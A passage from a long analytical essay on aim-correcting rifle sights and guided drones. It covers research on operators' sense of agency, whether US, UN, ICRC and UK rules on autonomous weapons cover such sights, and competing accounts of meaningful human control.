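The delay, by contrast, should weaken the operator's sense of control. Control ratings fell steadily as the dot took longer to respond, and the waits at Fort Sill were much longer than 700 milliseconds. However, a soldier can see the crosshairs and feel the trigger stop, so the wait has an obvious cause, whereas the students had only a vague warning that the dot might lag or escape their control. Instructors also commonly teach shooters to squeeze so smoothly that the moment of firing comes as a slight surprise, so a shot can feel like the shooter's own even if they didn't know exactly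 when the rifle would fire.

### Telling a machine to act

A drone pilot who marks a target and lets the software fly the rest of the way is giving an instruction. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, tested a simple version of this online. In their main experiment, people pressed a key, a synthetic voice said "left" or "right", and then a game character moved that way to win or lose points. Sometimes people chose the direction with an arrow key, and sometimes they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

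To the 47 people whose data the researchers analysed, the gap between key press and voice seemed about 42 milliseconds shorter than expected, which indicates a feeling of agency. The gap between the voice and the character's movement did not seem shorter. Choosing the direction made no difference to how long either gap seemed. When asked directly, however, people mostly said that they had caused the movement if they had chosen the direction, and mostly said that they had not if the computer had chosen it.

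By analogy, a pilot might not feel that the final dive was theirs, but on reflection would still accept having caused the strike. The timing result is weaker evidence than it looks because the second gap was between two computer actions, and the researchers did not measure the whole gap from the person's key press to the movement. They also caution that their results may not apply to autonomous command and control systems.

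Didion and colleagues recommend adding friction, such as a pause, where designers want people to think about their responsibility. A release delay is already a pause, but the soldier spends it lining up crosshairs, which leaves little attention for anything else.

Machines can also act through the person's own body. In 2019, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes used electrical muscle stimulation to speed up people's reactions, "without compromising agency" according to their paper's title. The stimulation moves the muscle before the person would have moved it. If this worked on a trigger finger, the shooter could feel that they had fired even though the machine had started the movement. The machine might even start the movement before the shooter had finished deciding, in which case their feeling of agency would not be evidence that they had made a decision.

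### Soldiers and the sense of agency

Soldiers may start with a weaker sense of agency than the students in most experiments. Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, let participants give each other real, painful electric shocks for money. Sometimes participants chose freely whether to give a shock, and sometimes an experimenter ordered them to. A tone followed each key press, and participants estimated the time between the two.

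The 39 civilian students felt more agency when they chose freely than when they followed orders. The 38 first-year Belgian officer cadets showed no reliable difference, because they felt relatively little agency even when they chose freely. A second study found the same pattern in 28 other junior cadets and 27 privates. But 30 senior cadets, who had trained as officers for about five years, responded much like the civilians.

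Caspar and colleagues suggest that following orders weakens the sense of agency and that training people to be accountable restores it. They checked whether cadets with less felt agency had dropped out, and found that those who stayed had less than those who left. But they didn't follow the same people over time, and the privates had less education than the senior cadets. The finding matters for smart rifles because privates are the soldiers most likely to carry them, and they might have less felt agency for an aim aid to reduce.

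Two experiments come closer to weapons. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 Belgian cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack an enemy on a simulated radar screen. In the hard cases, the enemy would kill five allies if the cadet did nothing, but an attack might kill up to 30 allies nearby. The computer gave basic visual help, added a risk score, or recommended whether to attack.

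On a scale from −100 to 100, the cadets' sense of responsibility averaged 84 with basic help, 72 with the risk score and 59 with the recommendation. Their interval estimates didn't change with the level of help, but suggested less felt agency in the hard cases than in the easy ones.

A follow-up by the same group, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), used AI advisers with aggressive or cautious tendencies. Both types reduced the cadets' stated responsibility, but this time the timing measure showed more agency in the hard cases. The fall in stated responsibility therefore looks fairly solid, while the timing results do not. In both experiments the computer helped with the decision. A sight that only corrects aim leaves the decision to the soldier, so its effect on felt responsibility could be much smaller.

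### Feeling in control and being in control

Together, these studies make it plausible that weak aim correction leaves the operator's sense of agency intact and that strong correction reduces it. They can't show how much correction would reduce it on a real weapon, because none of them combined machine assistance with harm to a real person. The pointer, dot and robot-arm experiments didn't involve firing at anyone, the drone operators had assistance only in a simulation, and Caspar's participants hurt a real person without a machine's help.

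Even a good measurement of the operator's sense of agency would not show who controlled the shot. Suppose a soldier locks onto a gunman in a crowd, and the lock slips to someone beside the gunman just before the rifle fires. The soldier expects a shot and a falling man, and both happen. Under the comparator theory, the outcome matches the expectation, so the soldier would probably feel full agency over a shot at someone they never chose.

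People can also feel less agency over their own actions. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment in which this happened when people believed that another person had caused the result. A soldier who has heard that the sight "does the aiming" might likewise feel detached from a shot that they chose, aimed and could have stopped.

### What the feeling may still affect

Soldiers' sense of agency could still affect how carefully they choose their targets. The best available test, Fire! Do Not Fire!, gives little cause for alarm. As the cadets felt less responsible, they did not reliably attack more often, and they picked the option with the lowest expected losses 93–96% of the time at every level of computer help. But the computer's recommendations were always sound, so a cadet who followed them without thinking would also have scored well. The experiment can't show how cadets who feel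 less responsible would respond to bad advice.

There is even less evidence on whether operators are willing to intervene, for example by letting go of the trigger during a release delay. Caspar and colleagues wanted to know whether a stronger sense of agency helps people refuse bad orders, but almost nobody in their experiments disobeyed. In a later brain-imaging study, *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, officer cadets felt less agency than civilians when they disobeyed orders, even to help someone. The study doesn't show that this made them less willing to disobey. Overruling a machine may also be easier than defying an officer.

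The link between an operator's sense of agency and later distress is plausible but indirect. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* notes that killing in combat predicts post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) even after researchers control for combat exposure. It also cites a US Air Force finding that 4% of drone operators screened positive for a raised risk of PTSD, compared with estimates of 12–17% among close-combat veterans. But drone operators work far from enemy fire, so the difference may have nothing to do with agency.

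Comparing drone operators with one another avoids some of that problem. The review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* reports preliminary evidence that operators who carry out strikes have more moral distress and burnout than those who only watch, although their rates of diagnosed PTSD may be no higher. If causing a death is part of what distresses them, a weapon that makes soldiers feel less responsible might spare them some suffering. It could also reduce the reluctance that makes them check again before firing.

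## Do the rules on autonomous weapons cover a weapon that corrects aim?

The rules on autonomous weapons usually don't cover a weapon that only corrects aim. Most rules and proposals use the same test: whether the weapon, once switched on, can select and engage (use force against) targets without further human intervention. If a soldier picks one drone out of several and the sight tracks it and times the shot, the machine helps engage the target, but the weapon doesn't meet the test because the soldier selected it. That changes if the software also chooses the target.

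A weapon that corrects aim could face tighter restrictions if it counts as autonomous. In the US, most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for international humanitarian law (IHL), wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people. If a smart rifle sight counted as an autonomous weapon, that ban would stop soldiers from using it even against enemy fighters.

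### Three definitions

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a legal study from the University of Exeter, finds the test in most definitions, though the wording varies:

| Source | An autonomous weapon |
|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" |
| ICRC (2026) | can "select and engage" one or more targets "without human intervention" |
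| UN expert group (September 2026) | is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life, without intervention by its human operator |

The UN wording looks the narrowest, because it also requires the machine to identify the target and the engagement to be lethal. The lethality requirement makes little difference to a rifle sight. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the experts' chair explained just before they adopted the text that the word "capable" also applies to the manner of engagement. A sight with a mode for ground targets can help to kill people, even if an army uses it only against drones.

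### The American rules

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version was probably still in force in August 2026, because Sari cites it in a paper with sources from that month.

The Directive also defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a weapon may find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and guide a munition on its final approach, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. This covers almost everything the SMASH sight does in a normal shot, including the boxes and the gated trigger. The list doesn't include motors that turn a barrel, but it is open-ended, and steering a munition onto its target is a bigger intervention than turning a rifle by a few degrees.

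Designers of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate them when they use force. The US government treats "appropriate" as flexible, so the level can vary with the weapon and the situation. The rule requires human judgment about using force, but it doesn't require a person to operate the weapon by hand. A soldier who chose the target and decided to fire has presumably exercised that judgment, even if a computer timed the shot.

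Senior Pentagon officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. The deputy secretary can waive this in urgent cases. Several kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode designed to work autonomously
- autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or mass attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only objects
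- autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, on the same two conditions
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

So a sight like SMASH is exempt from senior review if the operator selects the target in every mode, and it would lose that exemption if the software selected the target in even one. But a supervised gun at an American base could choose which incoming drones to shoot down and still be exempt, because it defends a crewed base against objects. The Directive therefore focuses most scrutiny on weapons that could select people. This makes sense because shooting the wrong drone rarely kills anyone, but it is less reassuring when the same sight can target both drones and people.

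### What the UN experts agreed

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiaries. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, most recently in a Group of Governmental Experts. In September 2026 the group adopted a text that describes these weapons and sets out "elements" of a possible agreement. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed to the text.

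The text excludes weapons whose users have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. Fixing only the category of target in advance is not enough to exclude a weapon. In the UN transcript, the chair's example of a specific group is a particular formation that the attackers have identified.

This distinction could decide how the rules treat a smart sight. If a soldier marks three approaching drones and the sight fires at whichever one lines up first, the soldier has determined the group, so the weapon falls outside the description. If the soldier instead sets the sight to fire at any drone that flies into view, the soldier has determined only a category, and the weapon probably falls inside the description, even though the two shots could look identical to an onlooker.

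The experts also considered wording about a weapon's purpose or primary function but did not adopt it. The chair summed up the result as "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon instead depends on what the weapon is *intended* to engage. The two approaches could lead to different classifications of a sight that sometimes picks a new target when it loses the old one, if its makers never intended it to do so.

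The description does not settle whether a sight's capabilities include whatever a software update could make it do. If they do, most motorised guns with cameras could count as autonomous weapons. If only the installed software counts, an update could turn a sight into an autonomous weapon without any change to its hardware.

It is also unclear which components count as part of the weapon. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components, while the adopted text refers to components "operating together". The chair said the meaning was much the same. Sari disputes this in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), arguing that the new phrase could cover a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, a program checks it and another node attacks. If a radar in such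 a network found a drone, software assigned it to a rifle with a smart sight and a soldier confirmed the lock, the soldier would still be intervening. No one would be intervening if the software instead assigned the drone to a remote gun mount that accepted each assignment automatically.

Besides the description, the text requires control and human judgment, and includes measures to reduce risk and provisions on accountability. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session held the day before adoption, the chair removed one paragraph because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language. Austria regretted the loss. Turkey joined the consensus but stated for the record that the text created no new obligations and should not be read as demanding constant direct human control. In *UN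 Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch says the report understates the progress states had made but is a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty.

### The November conference

In November 2026, states at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and they put off deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the US preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing international humanitarian law sufficient. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the CCW works by consensus, so a few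 opponents can block a treaty.

At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate had said that autonomous weapons could have humanitarian advantages and that each state should decide for itself how humans control them, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the meeting. Austria argued that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disagreements.

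The UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, but such resolutions don't bind states. The expert group's description is therefore a working text, and countries don't have to use it to classify their rifle sights.

### The Red Cross and the UK

Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow others with limits on their targets and on the area, duration and situations of their use. *Autonomous weapons* (2026), an ICRC statement made during the November conference, urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control, a standard with several competing interpretations.

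According to the ICRC's 2021 position, the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack. A soldier with a gated trigger knows who the target is but not exactly when the rifle will fire. The ICRC's definition requires the weapon to select the target as well as engage it, so the unknown timing alone does not make the rifle autonomous.

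The British government has no separate law on autonomous weapons. Its 2022 policy paper on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain has also interpreted selection narrowly. In 2018, as Sari recounts, it told the UN experts that Phalanx, an automatic ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, could detect targets using parameters set by its controller, but could not both detect and select them on its own reasoning. By that standard, a sight that waits for a soldier to choose a target is far from autonomous.

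The Ministry of Defence also issued JSP 936, its general rules on dependable AI, in 2024. They apply to military AI whether or not it is in an autonomous weapon, so a British smart sight that uses machine learning should have to meet them.

### What does it mean to select a target?

The experts never agreed on what it means for a weapon to "select" a target. Sari starts from the word's ordinary meaning, which is to choose between alternatives. On this view, a missile that homes in on a radar its crew has chosen does not select a target, even if it uses sensors to hit more accurately. A landmine doesn't either, because it reacts to whoever steps on it without comparing candidates. Like the missile, a rifle that corrects its aim at a locked target would not be selecting it.

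But in 2015 the ICRC used a much broader meaning of selecting a target, which included searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it. On that reading, SMASH does much of the selecting itself. It would still fall short of the ICRC's full definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person has to choose the target and fire, but the gap would be smaller than the makers suggest.

The UN drafts moved back and forth between broad and narrow readings, and some versions came closer to covering smart sights than the final one:

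| Date | Functions in the UN wording |
|---|---|
| 2019 | "identification, selection or engagement" |
| August 2024 | "identify, select and engage a target, or support" those tasks |
| November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" |
| May 2025 | "select and engage" |
| September 2026 | "identifying, selecting, and engaging" |

Whether the rules cover a smart sight depends mostly on small differences in wording. A sight that finds people by itself might qualify if the listed functions are joined by "or", because autonomy in one function is then enough to raise concern, whereas "and" requires the machine to perform all of them. The August 2024 wording included a clause, removed by November, that could have covered a smart sight through the word "support", since drawing boxes around possible targets supports the soldier's selection.

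In May 2025 the chair dropped "identify", reasoning that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Some states objected that the two were distinct phases of targeting. The ICRC, reversing its earlier approach, then proposed restoring the word and defining it. Under its definition, a system identifies when it "scans an environment for potential targets" and matches a person or object against a stored profile. SMASH does almost exactly this when it draws its boxes. The December 2025 draft restored the word without the definition.

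Sari finds five meanings of "identify" in the talks, ranging from detecting that something is there to deciding that it is a lawful target. SMASH's boxes involve only matching a profile, so anyone who reads that a sight "identifies targets" needs to know which meaning the writer intends.

Sari argues that a definition of autonomous weapons should focus on how the operator and the system divide the work, rather than on a single moment of selection. In NATO doctrine, selection is a long process. People narrow a pool of possible targets using political, military and legal criteria, then confirm the target just before attacking. Even with a truly autonomous weapon, people have usually chosen the category of target and written the target profile.

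This fits smart sights well, because a soldier who locks onto whatever the software has just drawn a box around leaves more of the choice to the machine than one who spotted the target unaided.

### Applying the test to each design

For the ordinary version of each design, the answer is fairly clear:

| Design | Usual answer | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed aim point | Outside | Very little, because the shooter aims and fires |
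| Trigger gating | Outside | The software locks onto targets by itself and fires while the trigger is down |
| Motor-moved weapon | Outside | The software chooses a target and turns the barrel to it |
| Motor-moved arm | Outside | A version with a camera steers the arm to a target it has chosen |
| Terminal guidance | Outside if the pilot marked the target | The drone searches for another target when it loses the marked one |
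| Brain–computer interface | Outside if the decoded choice is really the operator's | The software chooses when the signal is unclear |

Ranking threats does not by itself make a sight autonomous, as long as the soldier still chooses which target to lock. The answer is less clear if the software locks onto the nearest drone automatically and the soldier can only fire or not fire, because the software has then made the comparison between alternatives that Sari regards as the core of selection. But the soldier can see the locked drone and refuse the shot, so no engagement takes place without a human decision about that drone. An automatic lock on a clearly displayed target is therefore probably just outside the definitions, although a soldier with half a second to decide may do little more than approve the software's choice.

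*Switching the lock* after the soldier has squeezed the trigger is more serious, because the soldier decided to fire at a different target. If the software is designed to move to a better target, it has selected one and can engage it without further intervention. If the lock slips because two people cross paths, the change is more naturally called a tracking error. Sari's account supports this distinction, since a slip involves no choice. But many trackers recover a lost target by comparing the objects in view with a stored image and taking the best match. A program that does this after the soldier's decision is choosing between candidates, even though its purpose is to find the original target.

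*Firing at whatever enters the frame* is the clearest case for coverage. Suppose a soldier points a rifle at a doorway and holds the trigger down, and the sight fires the rifle as soon as it detects a person. The soldier has chosen a place and a category of target, but the machine determines which person in that category to shoot and when. A manufacturer could argue that holding the trigger is a form of human intervention, but once the trigger is down, the shot requires no further action from the soldier.

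Drones raise the same issue over longer distances. The original 2012 version of the US Directive already barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform from selecting and engaging new targets after losing its communications link. Under that rule, a drone that lost its link could continue towards the truck its pilot had marked but could not pick another one. The Israeli Harpy is far more autonomous. It flies into an area, searches for radar signals and compares them with a library of hostile ones. It attacks a match without human approval, so its users know what kind of object it will hit but not which one.

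### Should the rules cover aim correction?

The best reason to leave aim correction outside the rules on autonomous weapons is that a person still chooses whom to shoot, so the main worry about those weapons doesn't arise. Investigators can ask that person why they made the choice, and ordinary international humanitarian law already governs it.

A broader definition would also be hard to limit. At the first UN session of 2026, some delegations feared that even the existing draft might cover homing missiles that armies can use lawfully. A definition that covered any machine help with aiming would include the gyro gunsight of 1941. Combined with the ICRC's proposed ban, it would bar soldiers from using SMASH against other soldiers. They would go back to ordinary sights, which could mean more stray bullets in crowded places.

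Critics can accept all this and still object that the test is too formal, because it depends only on whether a person selected the target, not on how much the software shaped that selection. A manufacturer could automate finding targets, ranking them and locking on, leave the soldier one button to press, and argue that the weapon is not autonomous. Blanchard and Bruun describe a similar danger with decision-support software, where a person can end up passively approving the machine's recommendations.

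Their comparison also shows why a smart sight fits neither category well. Autonomous weapons operate only during a mission, when forces identify and attack targets, whereas decision-support software can be used at every stage from planning onwards. Aim correction is part of the attack, but it happens after a person has chosen the target. The boxes appear before that choice, as decision support does, but they are part of the weapon. If states regulated autonomous weapons and decision support separately, each set of rules could omit part of the sight on the assumption that the other covered it.

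Blanchard and Bruun set out three options for decision support: adding it to the talks on autonomous weapons, starting a separate process, or giving it no special treatment. They think the similarities and differences between decision support and autonomous weapons could justify any of the three. The first option would bring a sight's boxes and rankings into the UN talks, but not its motors or its gated trigger. The CCW's members could agree on little in November, so adding another technology looks unlikely to speed up the talks.

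A defender of the current rules can reply that weapons outside the definition are still regulated. This is a good reply in the US, where the duty of human judgment and the duty to obey IHL also apply to semi-autonomous weapons. It is weaker at the UN, where the new requirement for control and human judgment applies only to lethal autonomous weapons. American policy therefore covers more weapons on this point than the UN text that many states want to turn into a treaty.

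Aim correction itself is a small part of the gap in the rules. A motor that steadies a barrel on a target the soldier chose raises few of the problems these rules are meant to solve. The harder problems come from functions that makers package with it, such as automatic locks and trackers that look for a replacement target. States could regulate those functions directly, for example by requiring a sight to drop its lock and block the shot whenever it can no longer reliably confirm that it is following the original target. That rule would apply whether or not the weapon counted as autonomous. Soldiers would lose some time when several drones attack at once, because they would have to lock on again after each interruption.

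## Where does meaningful human control lie when aim is shared?

The rules on autonomous weapons mostly depend on who selected the target. Meaningful human control is a broader and more contested standard, under which people must keep enough control over the use of force to be answerable for it. It can apply to any weapon, including a rifle that nobody would call autonomous. Writers disagree about what the control has to consist of, and three cases show how much that matters for shared aim:

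- A soldier locks a gated rifle onto a gunman 100 metres away and pulls the trigger. The rifle fires half a second later.
- A soldier locks a motor-moved rifle onto the same gunman. Motors turn the barrel towards him, and the rifle fires as soon as the soldier pulls the trigger.
- A drone pilot marks a military truck and then loses the radio link. The drone flies the last 12 seconds by itself.

### Information and time to intervene

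The British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty rule on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Article 36 (2016) derives the standard from two premises: a machine should not apply force without any human control, and a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without real awareness of the situation, is not in control.

The group concludes that the weapon must be predictable, reliable and understandable to its users. Users need accurate information about the purpose of the attack, the weapon and the surroundings. A person must judge and act in time, with some possibility of intervening later, and someone must answer for the result. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, add that the user must act while the information is still relevant. What counts as timely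 can range from picoseconds to days, and the intervention can come from a person, a process or another system.

The gated rifle does fairly well here, because the soldier's information is unlikely to go out of date in half a second. The motor-moved rifle is more doubtful, because a soldier who can't tell where the motors have pointed the barrel lacks information about what the shot will do.

For the drone, time and area matter most. In equally complex surroundings, Article 36 argues, control shrinks as a weapon operates for longer and over a larger area. Twelve seconds on the way to one truck is not much of either, so the drone probably passes. It would fail if it switched to a truck the pilot had never considered, because the group reads international humanitarian law as requiring human judgment about each attack. (One attack can include several targets, so a pilot who marked a convoy may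 have authorised both trucks.)

### Informed decisions

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) start from weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. In their view, operators must make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, weapon and context to judge whether the attack is lawful. They also require testing and training to ensure that operators can control the weapon effectively.

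A person could sit in a room and fire a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on, but would have no meaningful control over the weapon. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range does have control, even though all the pilot's information comes from sensors and the missile steers itself.

All three cases can pass this test. The drone is much like a missile that nobody can recall, and Horowitz and Scharre accept such missiles if trained operators understand how they behave. The rifles pass if the soldiers understand the delay or the motors. But a soldier who locks onto whatever the software puts in a box and squeezes the trigger is uncomfortably close to the person with the light bulb.

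The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts critical of autonomous weapons, went further in 2014 and asked for a means of quickly suspending or aborting any attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have never been able to call back a projectile, even a thrown rock.

### Responding to reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, base their account on philosophical work on free will. A person with a severe phobia may have good reasons to go outside and help someone, yet be unable to act on them. The person's mind still causes the behaviour, but the behaviour doesn't respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think control over a machine can fail in the same way, and they set two conditions for meaningful human control.

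Their *tracking* condition requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. If children were at the target, the system would have to register that and behave differently. An attack that goes well when no children are there isn't enough to meet the condition.

The motor-moved rifle can fail this condition badly. Suppose the gunman drops his weapon, so the soldier swings the rifle towards a second gunman and fires. If the lock stays on the first man, the motors pull the barrel back towards him, and the shot follows a reason the soldier has abandoned. The drone can't respond to a child beside the truck either. But the relevant reasons can also be those of designers or commanders, who can keep a machine away from situations it can't handle. For self-driving cars, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest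 separate lanes. A drone might therefore be under meaningful human control on an empty supply road but not in a town.

The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. It can fail even when everyone means well. In one example, programmers know a weapon's limits but leave the moral decisions to commanders, who accept that role but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen with a gated rifle if its engineers expected soldiers to watch for bystanders while soldiers believed that the sight would never fire at a bad moment.

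### From philosophy to design

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) turn tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can build for. Their examples are automated cars and hiring software, but the properties carry over to weapons quite easily.

1. *Moral limits on use.* Designers specify where the system can operate and where it ought to. Some aircraft already block pilots' commands that would take them outside safe limits, and a sight could likewise block shots outside agreed conditions.
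2. *Compatible pictures of the situation.* The soldier must know what the software has locked, and the software may need to represent bystanders as well as the target.
3. *Usable control.* Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.
4. *Links to human decisions.* People must know they are responsible when they make a decision, and investigators must be able to work back from a result to the decisions that led to it.

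Property 3 has a simple form:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A soldier with the authority to stop a shot lacks the ability if there is no time to do it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think shared control is a promising way to keep authority and ability in balance, especially when a situation changes quickly in ways the designers didn't foresee. That seems right for a car whose driver can feel the steering wheel move and push back, but it is less clear for a weapon that acts once, in a fraction of a second.

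### Decisions made in advance

People may be able to exercise control before the action starts. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would study a weapon's behaviour in simulation, slowed down if necessary, and then authorise particular actions under particular conditions. They would stay responsible for actions too fast for anyone to judge at the time.

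Devitt is writing about autonomous weapons, but an army could also write a directive for a rifle sight. It might forbid gated shots at people in crowds, or cancel any shot that the gate had not released within a second. A later paper with the same main title as Devitt's, *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), proposes replacing the idea of control with command, partly because it seems paradoxical to build autonomous weapons and then restrict them to satisfy a control requirement.

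Roff and Moyes reject the idea that orders from higher levels are enough, and want human judgment at the tactical level about each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, likewise argue that a Dutch view locating control at the planning stage is too permissive. With rifles, the critics have the better case, because a soldier is present and can see things no directive anticipated, such as a man starting to raise his hands. A directive could still set limits on the machine's part of the shot.

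### Where the accounts agree and split

| What control requires | Gated rifle | Motor-moved rifle | Drone without a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and timely intervention | Passes if the soldier can still stop the shot | Passes if the soldier can tell where the barrel points | Probably passes on a short flight to the marked truck |
| Informed decisions | Passes if the soldier understands the delay | Passes after good testing and training | Passes, like a missile |
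| Tracking and tracing | Passes while the soldier can react | Fails if motors hold the barrel on an abandoned target | Passes only where civilians are very unlikely to appear |
| The four design properties | Passes if the soldier has time to use the power to stop | Passes if the soldier knows what is locked and can override the motors | Passes only within limits people set beforehand |
| Command in advance | Passes if the directive covers the delay | Passes if the directive covers the correction | Passes if the directive covers loss of the link |

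None of these writers thinks that a person must point the weapon or time the shot by hand. Looking back on the debate for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, Roff notes that even the earliest version of the idea did not require physical control of the weapon. They also agree that a human button-press isn't enough by itself. They disagree mainly about what must happen after the person commits to the attack. Horowitz and Scharre require nothing further if the decision was a good one, whereas the tracking condition requires the system to keep responding to reasons until the end.

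### Half a second

That split matters most during the release delay. If a bystander walks towards the line of fire at 1.5 metres per second and the rifle fires half a second after the trigger pull, then

distance moved = 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 m

A walking person seen from the side is roughly 30 centimetres across. If the middle of a bystander's body is 75 centimetres from the line of fire when the operator pulls the trigger, there is a clear gap of 60 centimetres, but the bystander has walked into the line of fire by the time the rifle fires. With a four-second delay, the bystander could start 6 metres away and still be in the way.

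The soldier's first consent may not cover the shot, because the soldier agreed to shoot a particular man along a clear line, and the line is no longer clear. Horowitz and Scharre's point about thrown rocks doesn't help, because the round is still in the chamber during the release delay. Devitt observes that when someone wanders in after launch and is harmed, people have generally regarded the harm as terrible but not immoral, provided the shooter did their best. That excuse is weaker here because the designers added this delay before the launch.

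Where meaningful human control lies depends largely on how the trigger works. If one pull commits the rifle to fire when the aim is right, the soldier consents once, based on information that becomes outdated while the rifle waits to fire. If the soldier has to keep squeezing the trigger, consent continues for as long as they keep watching and choose not to let go.

Letting go of the trigger probably cancels the shot with SMASH, because the trigger still has to finish its travel after the barrier clears, and it shouldn't move without a finger pressing on it. Smart Shooter does not seem to have confirmed this explicitly.

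Even so, the soldier needs a quarter of a second to react, and so can respond only to what happens in the first half of the delay. In the second half, the bystander covers almost 40 centimetres. In practice the soldier can't intervene during that last quarter of a second, although *Warfare* (2026) cites a self-aiming rifle as an example of a system in which a human is "always able to intervene".

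A soldier who has started to pull the trigger of an ordinary rifle can't stop instantly either. But if the soldier is unsure and does nothing, an ordinary rifle doesn't fire, whereas a gated rifle does if the trigger is already held back.

Scopes make this worse for people close to the shooter. A typical four-power scope shows an area about 12 metres wide at 100 metres, but only 1.2 metres wide at 10 metres. Someone walking across, 10 metres in front of the soldier, could be outside the scope's view when the soldier pulls the trigger and in the line of fire 0.4 seconds later.

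The only check mentioned in published descriptions of SMASH is whether the barrel lines up with the point where the target will be. A bystander who steps in front of the target might break the lock and prevent the shot, but the lock could also move to the bystander. At 300 metres, a bullet takes about 0.4 seconds to arrive, so the rifle has to point 1.2 metres ahead of someone running at 3 metres per second. A bystander standing between the soldier and that point would be in the bullet's path but wouldn't block the camera's view of the runner.

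A machine could in principle make this check better than a soldier, because it could look for people near the bullet's path until the instant of release, without the quarter-second reaction time. At 100 metres, a walking bystander moves only 18 centimetres while the bullet is in flight. Roff and Moyes allow another system to intervene, so on their account this extra automation could increase human control. But the machine would have to detect people reliably, including those partly hidden or just outside the camera's view.

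### The hostage scenario

Smart Shooter advertises SMASH for shooting a criminal or terrorist hiding behind a hostage. The shooter selects the target in the sight and "commits and pulls the trigger". The computer then makes the "split-second decision on the optimum moment to fire".

Suppose 10 centimetres of the captor's head shows beside the hostage's, and the shooter aims at the middle of that strip. If shots scatter sideways with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, about 31% will land more than 5 centimetres off target, towards the hostage. With a standard deviation of 2.5 centimetres, only about 2% will. A police marksman would have good reason to want help that reduced scatter this much.

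But the hostage can move too. A head that moves at 30 centimetres per second travels 15 centimetres in half a second, which is more than the width of the strip. The right moment to fire therefore depends on the hostage's position as well as the captor's, and on whether the captor has started to surrender. Smart Shooter doesn't explain what makes a moment "optimum". If it means only that the bullet should reach the captor's predicted position, the gate could open just as the hostage leans into the bullet's path. The company also doesn't say whether releasing the trigger would stop the shot.

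Horowitz and Scharre could accept this shot if the shooter knew exactly what the computer checks. The shot would be much harder to accept under the tracking condition, because the gate may not respond at all to the hostage's safety, which is the most important reason to wait.

### Does a steadier weapon give the shooter more control?

There is a good argument that aim correction increases human control. A shooter who intends to hit one man but hits a child instead does not control the result in the way that matters most. Devitt's expert archer has meaningful control, while a novice who can't guide the arrow to the target lacks it. If skill gives people control by making results match their intentions, it is hard to see why a machine that does the same should take control away.

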